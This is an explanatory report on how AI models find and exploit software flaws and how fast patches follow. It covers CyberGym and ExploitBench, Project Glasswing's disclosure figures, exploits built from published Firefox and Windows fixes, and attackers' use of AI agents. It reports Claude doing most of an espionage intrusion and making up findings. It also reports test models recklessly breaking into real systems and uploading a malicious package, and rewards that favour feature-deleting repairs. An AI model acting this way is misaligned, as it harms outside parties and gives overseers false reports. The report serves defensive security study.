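Exploits are easy to check, and benchmarks take advantage of this. CyberGym contains 1,507 past software flaws. The model gets a description of each flaw and must write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the repaired version doesn't crash on the same code, which links the crash to the right flaw without human review. ExploitGym, with 898 flaws, hides text that a model can read only by gaining control of the program. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench uses 405 smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain, and measures how much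 simulated money the model steals.

These checks have gaps too. A program with several flaws may crash because of a different flaw from the one described, so ExploitGym uses a language model to judge whether the exploit used the intended one. ExploitGym also estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow full control. A perfect attacker might therefore score about 65%, and someone who expected 100% would underestimate it. But these problems are small compared with the difficulty of showing that a repair is complete.

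Easy checking affects training as well as measurement. Reinforcement learning depends on an automatic check to reward good attempts, and for exploits that check is fast, takes little compute and is seldom wrong. ExploitBench divides success into 16 levels, from limited access to memory up to full control. A developer who used such a scale in training could reward a model for partial progress long before its first complete exploit. Partial rewards matter because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, as Yin and colleagues found with their small attacker model.

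Training a model with a faulty check on repairs would make careless repairs more common. The quickest way to remove a flaw is often to remove the feature that contains it, and a model rewarded for this would do it again. If the contest had rewarded every defending agent that removed a flaw, it would have rewarded 25 agents, 14 of which lost points for availability or had some other interruption.

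Developers can check repairs more strictly by trying several different exploits against the repaired program, using tests that the model hasn't seen, and watching whether services stay up, as the contest platform did. This takes more work than checking an exploit, because a person has to decide what the program is supposed to do before a computer can test whether it still does it.

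## Whether flaws can be repaired as fast as they are found

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users run a repaired program. Someone first has to reproduce the flaw, confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. The program's maintainers then get a private report, write a repair, test it and release a new version, which users still have to install. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up the later steps.

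The slowest step limits how quickly a project can fix flaws. If the project receives 20 valid reports a week and its maintainers can repair five, the backlog grows by 15 a week, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes it grow faster.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch if one appears sooner. This gives users time to update, but it also means outsiders learn about most AI-found flaws months late and have to judge the work by summary figures.

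### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic publishes such figures for Project Glasswing, in which the company and about 50 partners search important software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the figures as of May 22 for more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Six independent security firms did nearly all of the checking.

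| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Flaws among the 530 that maintainers had patched | 75 |

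Maintainers had repaired 75 serious flaws. That equals 0.3% of the scan's 23,019 candidates, but it isn't the repair rate for serious flaws, because the candidates are unconfirmed and include every severity. In a group of 6,202 candidates, nobody had yet checked 4,450, so the share that proved both real and serious should be calculated from the 1,752 that people did check. That share was 62.4%, or 1,094 candidates. If the rest hold up equally well, the scan has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

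The 530 reported flaws are not all among the 1,094 confirmed ones either. Some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a check, and Anthropic sent 1,129 of these, including 175 that the model rated high or critical. Removing those 175 from the 530 leaves 355. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. The sum of 355 and 827 is 1,182, which is more than the 1,094 in the table, perhaps because the checkers upgraded some flaws that the model had rated lower.

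Dividing 75 by 530 makes sense and gives 14%, but that figure combines reports that maintainers had had for weeks with others that had just arrived. Anthropic puts the average repair time for serious flaws at two weeks, but such an average can include only finished repairs. If maintainers fix two of ten flaws after 14 days each and leave the other eight open for a year, the average is still 14 days.

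Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day window. Some maintainers repair flaws without issuing a public advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. The reports also added work for maintainers who were already overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He suspected something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Overloaded maintainers could explain the low number of patches, but the objection about trust is harder to answer. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that anyone can later check that the company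 hasn't altered the report. Until Anthropic releases the report, however, outsiders can't tell whether the finding is real or serious.

### What had changed by November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard that counts flaws of all severities, including those found by other Claude models. In a security mailing list post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for May 22, which makes a comparison possible.

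| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a recorded patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers received about 149 reports a week and produced about 23 patches a week. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 open reports, even if no new ones arrived.

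The comparison also tests Anthropic's first reason. By November, all 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 would still have had no recorded patch, and the 90-day window can't account for that. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms, since most of the May reports had gone out unchecked, and others were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company had found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

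Checking findings is also a bottleneck. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through them. The list of candidates had reached 37,966. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had estimated in June that the original list alone would take about 2.4 years to work through at the early pace.

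Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed the ledger again when the project was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 repaired flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. The difference may partly be because findings appear in the ledger only when their disclosure windows close, but the ledger's own lists of advisories didn't match one another either.

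Garrity also found that Claude overrates severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms had also lowered Claude's ratings, so the headline counts of serious flaws should be substantially lower.

Garrity also doubted that over 90% of checked findings were real, because the ledger listed 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings, more than the 202 repaired ones. This criticism is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new fingerprint. But the company's rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so even if correct, it can overstate how many new flaws there are to repair.

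Delaying a report is risky because a criminal could find the flaw in the meantime and would not report it. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so someone else had found it during the delay.

### Owners who repair their own code

Organizations repair flaws much faster when they own the code and employ people to maintain it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for outside volunteers. These flaws may have been easier to fix than those in open-source software, so the comparison is rough.

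*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 Firefox source files over two weeks. While they confirmed and reported the first flaw, Claude produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked them to send all their findings at once, including those they had not checked. The 112 reports contained 22 vulnerabilities. Fourteen of these were serious, almost a fifth of the number of serious vulnerabilities Mozilla repaired in all of 2025.

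An early version of Mythos Preview then found far more. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the release of Firefox 150 in April repaired 271 flaws from this search. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. In the whole of April it shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks the number down:

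- 271 came from the announced search with Mythos Preview.
- 41 came from outside reports.
- 111 came from Mozilla's other internal work, split about equally between further finds by Mythos Preview, finds by other models, and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

Finding the flaws was the smaller part of Mozilla's work. It built a system that ran many searches in parallel, removed duplicates, and passed the results to engineers who knew the affected code. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. To save time, Mozilla did not build an exploit for each flaw. It assumes that certain kinds of crash are dangerous and fixes them, so some of its 180 high-severity flaws may never have been usable in an attack.

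Some repairs remove many flaws at once. Firefox's sandbox is the barrier that keeps a website away from the rest of the computer. Outside researchers had reported several ways out of it that relied on the same design weakness, and Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing the cases one by one. When Mozilla staff later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the new design had blocked many attempts to exploit that weakness.

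The higher pace lasted beyond April. Between February and late October, Mozilla released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159 alone contained 167. Such counts are hard to compare over time because Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws under one public identifier and now publishes an advisory for each, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. Other companies don't have to publish identifiers for flaws they find themselves, so a long list can simply mean that a company is open about its repairs.

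### One maintainer and 372 reports

Mozilla's 423 fixes in April would have come to about four each if a hundred contributors had shared them equally. The main maintainer of radare2, a free toolkit for analyzing compiled programs, received 372 reports in one email. The maintainer, who writes as pancake, looks after more than a million lines of code as a hobby. Radare2's rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

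In October, the maintainer had asked Anthropic to scan the project with a service it offers to open-source developers. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that every flaw in the batch came with a way to reproduce it and that none were false positives. OpenAI's tools had already led to one round of repairs earlier in the year. This is only one project, but its maintainer had no reason to make Anthropic's figures look better, and the result answers part of Schneier's concern about whether the findings are real.

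The developer's employer allowed two weeks of paid time for the repairs. With help from Claude Opus 5.5 and a small DeepSeek model, the maintainer fixed about 200 flaws in four days. A volunteer fixing one flaw each evening would have needed more than six months to fix as many.

The work also grew because searching the surrounding code for the same mistake could turn one report into four more. The 372 reports became roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. Each vulnerability also needs an advisory, so someone has to assess its impact and identify the change that introduced it. The maintainer wrote a separate program to help with the advisories.

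### Repairs written by AI

Anthropic included a proposed patch with each radare2 report. Many of these patches needed reworking because they removed the symptom but not its cause, ignored important design decisions, or left similar bugs nearby. The reproduction steps proved that something was wrong, but choosing the right repair required knowing how the code was meant to work.

Ben Asher and colleagues give an AI agent two tools for checking its own repairs. One tries to trigger the original bug again, and the other runs the program's tests to see if anything else broke. They found that the tools greatly improved the patches, but they regard passing both checks as the minimum for a plausible patch and advise maintainers to review such patches like any other contribution.

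DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Competing systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. The drop from finding to patching was much smaller than in Project Glasswing, but the contest left out most of what slows real projects down. The organizers knew where the flaws were and could prepare tests for them, and no maintainer had to accept the patches or support the code afterwards.

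Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and checks it with several tools, including other AI models that criticize the change. When Google announced it in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the process still depended on their time.

How much such tools help depends on how much of the work they take over. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job becomes

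1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Suppose a flaw takes ten hours in all, four of them for writing the patch. If AI writes the patch ten times faster, the job still takes 6.4 hours, and the maintainer can repair only about 1.6 times as many flaws. Larger gains require help with confirming, reviewing and testing as well. The radare2 maintainer used AI for several of these steps, which may explain the pace of 50 repairs a day, but still reviewed the code and checked every new finding by hand.

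### What a published fix gives away

Repairing a flaw also opens a patch gap. In open-source programs it usually begins before the new version is even released, because developers publish the fix in the source code first. Turning such a fix into an attack used to take weeks of specialized work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. If a fix reaches users G days after it becomes public and attackers need E days to build an exploit, users are exposed for

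G − E days, or not at all if E is larger than G.

If an update takes 19 days to reach users and attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, the update arrives in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, users are exposed for 18 days. Delivering the update in seven days shortens the exposure to six days, which is still worse than in the first case, where users weren't exposed at all.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how far AI has shortened E. They gave Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits for eight. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The fixes had been released to users a median of 19 days after they became public. Claude Opus 4.8, which was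 available to the public, wrote working exploits for two of the 18.

In March, Ben Asher and colleagues still argued that defenders had the advantage, because Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found, it succeeded in two cases. But they expected the gap to close soon, and the results with Mythos Preview support that prediction.

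Keeping the source code secret gives limited protection. The researchers also tested 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, using only the compiled programs and other material that Microsoft publishes. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it turned one of the "unlikely" ones into a full exploit. A company that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore postpone the wrong ones.

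Both tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers told the model which changes were security fixes. The Firefox engine ran on its own, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits only work for someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### An open-weight model against a complete browser

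In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, a freely available open-weight model whose security skills had surprised its developer, could carry out the whole process of turning Firefox security fixes into working exploits (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model had only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and had to recognize the security fixes itself. This is difficult because Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements, according to a German technology site's account of the full study (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026).

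GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

| Target | Model | Did the model know which changes were security fixes? | Result |
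|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview | Yes | Exploits for 8 of 18 fixes |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | Yes | Exploits for 8 of 21 fixes |
| Complete Firefox browser | GLM 5.3 | No | Exploits for 6 of 6 versions |
| Chrome browser | GLM 5.3 | No | No comparable exploit |

The last two rows measure something different from the first two. To break a version of Firefox, GLM 5.3 needed only one working attack, using any of the fixes then public, while Mythos Preview was scored on each fix separately. The table therefore doesn't show that GLM 5.3 is the better attacker.

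Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, excluding preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment, or at least about $17,000 for each of six versions. But an attacker who reuses the same setup pays for it only once, so the average cost per version falls toward $1,000 with each new release.

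Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by public fixes with another that nobody had published, so the results for those versions don't measure the danger of published fixes alone. According to KIberblick, the model rediscovered the unpublished flaw on its own in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on October 27. That should make further attacks of this kind harder.

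Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since attacks using better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between offense and defense.

None of the companies that ran GLM 5.3 for the study, including its developer Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and an attacker could describe an attack the same way.

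### Releasing fixes faster and in a different order

Mozilla reached a similar conclusion about the danger. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla saw signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some fixes for flaws that stronger models had found earlier. Firefox now gets weekly updates, as Chrome does, and Mozilla has gone back to withholding regression tests until the update is out. These tests check that a repaired flaw hasn't returned, but they can also show an attacker how to trigger it. Xiao and colleagues removed such tests from the material they gave their models, so attackers with access to the tests would have had an easier task than Mythos Preview did.

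Mozilla also plans to change the order in which it publishes fixes. Taking over Firefox usually requires at least two flaws, one in the code that displays web pages and one that lets the attacker out of the sandbox. If Mozilla publishes fixes for both in the same week, attackers can learn about both before users have either fix. If it publishes the second fix only after most users have installed the first, the published fixes never reveal a complete attack. Mozilla has not given a date for the change.

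When the plan delays a fix, anyone who finds the flaw independently has more time to exploit it. Mozilla says it doesn't want to slow repairs down, so it will have to coordinate several parts of its development process. An attacker could also get around the plan by finding flaws that no fix has revealed, as GLM 5.3 did with a second flaw in Epoch AI's tests. Mozilla hopes its own AI searches will leave few such flaws to find.

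Even weekly releases leave attackers time to act, because browsers need several days of testing before an update goes out and some users are slow to restart them. Epoch AI's exploits took less than two days. On Windows, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. Industrial equipment and medical devices often have fixed maintenance dates or depend on a manufacturer for new software, and updates for routers and phones can take weeks or months. If a hospital can update a scanner only twice a year and attackers need a day to turn a published fix into an attack, the scanner can remain exposed for almost six months, however quickly the manufacturer wrote the patch.

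## What the records show about attacks since these tools arrived

Anthropic and Epoch AI showed in tests that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks within hours or days. Software companies published far more fixes in 2026 than before, so attackers had more fixes to build attacks from. Public catalogs list when each flaw became known and when someone first reported an attack that used it, so it is possible to check whether attacks rose too.

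In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used such catalogs to estimate how early access to Claude Mythos Preview affected the companies in Project Glasswing.

### Comparing firms with and without access

The study covers 13 firms with access. Twelve were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the other, IBM, joined in May 2026. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms bar all of them from using its models. Mosk counted the flaws each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before the April launch and six months after it.

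As a check, Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel. This comparison ends in May because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in June without naming them, and they may have included some of the 26.

Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, uses firms without access to Mythos Preview to estimate what would have happened anyway. A simple before-and-after count would mix the effect of Mythos Preview with the effects of everything else that changed in 2026, including better public models. The numbers in this invented example are flaws disclosed per month.

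| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access | 30 | 90 | 3 times |
| Firms without access | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

Without the model, the firms with access would presumably also have disclosed 1.5 times as many flaws as before, or 45. They disclosed 90, so the model's estimated effect was to double the number. This estimate depends on the assumption that disclosures by both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

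Mosk worked with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. In the example, ln 3 − ln 1.5 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The real estimate was 0.784, and

e^0.784 ≈ 2.2,

so the firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as they would have without it. That is about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. With only 13 firms the estimate is rough, and a method designed for small groups gives a 95% range of about 1.4 to 3.4 times. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

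China's disclosure rules could bias the result. Since 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the law restricts what researchers may publish or share abroad. A constant difference cancels out in the calculation, so the rules would matter only if they or their enforcement changed around April 2026. Mosk found no sign of that. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and the share disclosed through independent channels hardly changed. The authorities could still have held back flaws that never reached a public database.

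The choice of firms is a more serious problem, because Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software producers, whose big security teams could have stepped up their searches with other tools. Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the 13 disclosed only about 1.4 times as many flaws, and the result was statistically borderline. Much of the gap between 1.4 and 2.2 may come from timing, since this comparison covers only the first two months of access. In those months, the effect compared with the Chinese firms was also only about 1.3 to 1.7 times.

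Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in disclosures from February onward, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 2.2 to 1.6 times. That may be too low, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March, but Mosk attributed any increase that month to Opus 4.6. Access to Mythos Preview probably increased disclosures, but the estimated size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison used.

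### What the firms with access found

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow above-average damage, rose by about 150%, more than any other type. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over the network without an account roughly doubled, as did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check. That last increase makes the overall rise more impressive, because AI searches tend to do best where a crash proves the flaw.

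The firms don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports either. That would have raised the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it, but the median fell from 75 days to 22.

The table shows the average number of flaws found each month per firm with access, broken down by who found them. These are raw counts that don't subtract the growth at other firms.

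| Finder | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outside researchers and organizations | 18 | 54 |
| Not known | 7 | 30 |
| All | 29 | 116 |

Mosk regards the eightfold rise in the firms' own finds as the most direct evidence that the model produced new discoveries. But those finds account for only about a third of the total increase, while outsiders contributed about 42%. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing firms, but public AI models probably helped many of the rest.

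Most of the new outside reports came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who did. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers without that specialty, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. They had apparently moved to software where they didn't have to compete with the model, which would spread some of the benefit to firms without access. But the shift is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw per specialist every two years, and part of it may have begun before the launch.

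Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. One measure uses flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates. Vendors with access took no longer to fix these flaws than before, relative to other vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, who pass many fixes on to users, still took a median of one day.

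Neither measure includes flaws that vendors haven't yet disclosed. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and most were still secret then. But the estimate of 36 per firm comes to only about 470 extra disclosures a month. So the lack of a slowdown doesn't conflict with the backlog of unpatched reports in Anthropic's figures.

### Whether attackers used the extra disclosures

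Each disclosure also informs attackers. Mosk checked two catalogs of exploited flaws, one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a larger one kept by VulnCheck. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited, with the share before the launch in brackets.

| Attackers used the flaw | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
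|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | −0.92 (1.42%) | −0.61 (1.64%), not significant |
| Within three months | −0.78 (1.73%), not significant | −1.24 (1.89%) |
| Before or on the day of disclosure (zero-day) | −0.85 (1.20%) | −0.87 (1.42%) |

The share of flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds compared with the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days fell by about 70% in that comparison and 60% in the other. The second comparison matters because the first evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears in the catalogs a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. In the study period, the catalogs recorded only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers used within three months. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

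The decline, if real, may reflect more disclosures rather than fewer attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of these, or 1.9%, within three months. Disclosures then rose by at least two thirds, to about 570 a month. If attackers still used 6.5 of them, the share would drop to 1.1%. Mosk did find that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same.

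Companies often learn of a zero-day because someone detects an attack. A flaw that a company finds by scanning its own code usually has no attack behind it, so finding more flaws this way would also lower the zero-day share.

The unchanged count is still evidence against the fear that disclosing more flaws leads to more attacks. If attackers had used the extra flaws as readily as the old ones, the count should have risen to about 11 a month. Other data suggest that the extra flaws were usable. Researchers published working demonstrations for about the same share of them as of earlier flaws, and a standard scoring system rated both groups as equally likely to attract attacks. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. In that case, more disclosures don't lead to more attacks, at least until AI gives attackers more capacity.

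But the numbers are small. With a 95% margin of error, the change in the number of flaws used within three months could be anywhere from a fall of two thirds to a rise of almost 40%. For flaws used within one month, it could be anywhere from a halving to more than a doubling. The count also covers only flaws disclosed up to May, and the largest jump in disclosures came afterwards. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 178 a month in April and May to 592 a month from June to September, and Google's rose from 267 to 671.

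The number of zero-days did not change either. A drop would be the best outcome for defenders, because it would mean the Glasswing firms were repairing flaws before attackers found them. These firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect this soon. Attackers had also probably prepared many of the summer's zero-days before April.

The study also can't show whether users installed the repairs. If half of a product's users ignore an update, attackers can still use the flaw against them a year later, long after a three-month window has ended. Attackers also had weaker tools than defenders. GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models of the period, scored 21.4 on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Most of the data predate GLM-5.3, the much stronger open-weight model that Epoch AI later used against Firefox.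 The results come from a period when defenders had a head start, and the pattern of attacks could change once attackers catch up.

### What attackers have done with AI

The catalogs record that someone used a flaw, but not whether AI helped. The main sources on AI's role are companies that run AI models or investigate break-ins.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group that it says worked for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It explored the networks, found and exploited flaws, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. People chose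 the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to start an attack and which data to take.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. At the midpoints of those ranges, six minutes of review for every two and a half hours of work, one person could in principle supervise 25 such intrusions at once.

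The operators also had to check Claude's findings, which were often overstated and sometimes made up. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully automated attacks. The company can see only how people use its own models, so similar attacks with other companies' models may have gone unreported. Its investigators also used Claude to analyze the large amount of data from the case.

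Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers, publishes reports every few months that trace the change since then. Its February report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), still described mostly productivity gains, with attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster.

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login step, in a widely used administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to attack many systems at once, but their mistakes probably interfered. Google told the vendor, which fixed the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that finding the exploit early "may have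 prevented" the attack. AI helped with one difficult part of the operation, but people still had to plan and run it.

By September, attackers were using AI agents for more of their work. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from earlier in the year in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours.

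The November report, covered in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), describes a server that attackers had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims and a system of several AI agents. When the makers of popular web applications announced patches, the system looked for the flaw behind each patch, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. Google had not seen this before. A person had still built the system and connected it to the models. The system was labelled a pilot in a note in one of its files, so it was probably at an early stage. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

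Attackers also use tools made for defenders. Security companies test their customers' networks with agents that imitate an intruder, and several are free to download. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Criminals and suspected Chinese spies both use such agents.

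Google says the agents trade stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. This helps organizations that monitor their networks, but not small businesses that don't. Google also expects the agents to become stealthier as the models improve. For now, unreliable AI output wastes both sides' time. The spies had to check Claude's output for fabrications, and defenders have to sort through large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work.

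### Attacks across the whole software industry

Google's statistics cover all vendors and run through August, while Mosk's count of exploited flaws covers 13 firms and ends with flaws disclosed in May. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that companies and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attacks also rose. The table gives the average number of flaws that attackers used per month, and its middle row is the difference between the other two.

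| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws used only after disclosure | 2.5 | 7 |
| All exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |

Attacks on flaws that were already public nearly tripled, while zero-days rose much less. This is consistent with attackers using AI to study patches, and Google suggests that AI may have played a part. But the statistics don't show which attackers used AI, and more published flaws could have led to more attacks even without AI.

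The rise is consistent with Mosk's findings, because attackers could have turned to other vendors' products, or most of the increase could have come after May. Google found that 14% of the exploited flaws were in security appliances and other equipment at the edge of a company's network, much of which comes from firms outside Project Glasswing. The two sources also count differently. VulnCheck's catalog includes many attacks on home routers and small web programs, and Mosk's data contain far more exploited flaws than Google's.

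August was unusual, with 22 zero-days. Excluding that month, the average for 2026 would be about 9.4 a month, only slightly above the 2025 average. One month is too short to establish a trend, and Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its zero-day counts can change as people discover past attacks.

Google also reports that half of the flaws AI probably found would let an attacker remotely run programs on the victim's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks the difference is largely because researchers point AI agents at important software instead of scanning everything, so it doesn't prove that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws.

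In one case, an agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. Defenders want such flaws found, but customers who took more than a week to install the fix were exposed to all six groups. Mascellino notes that Google treats confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet a trend.

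### Security tests that broke into real systems

Some break-ins in 2026 came from tests of AI models' hacking skills rather than from criminals. Developers normally run these tests on simulated networks. In four cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, a setup mistake had connected the test to the internet, and Claude models broke into real outside systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

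The testers had falsely told the models that they were in a simulation. This may have made the models less careful, since an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

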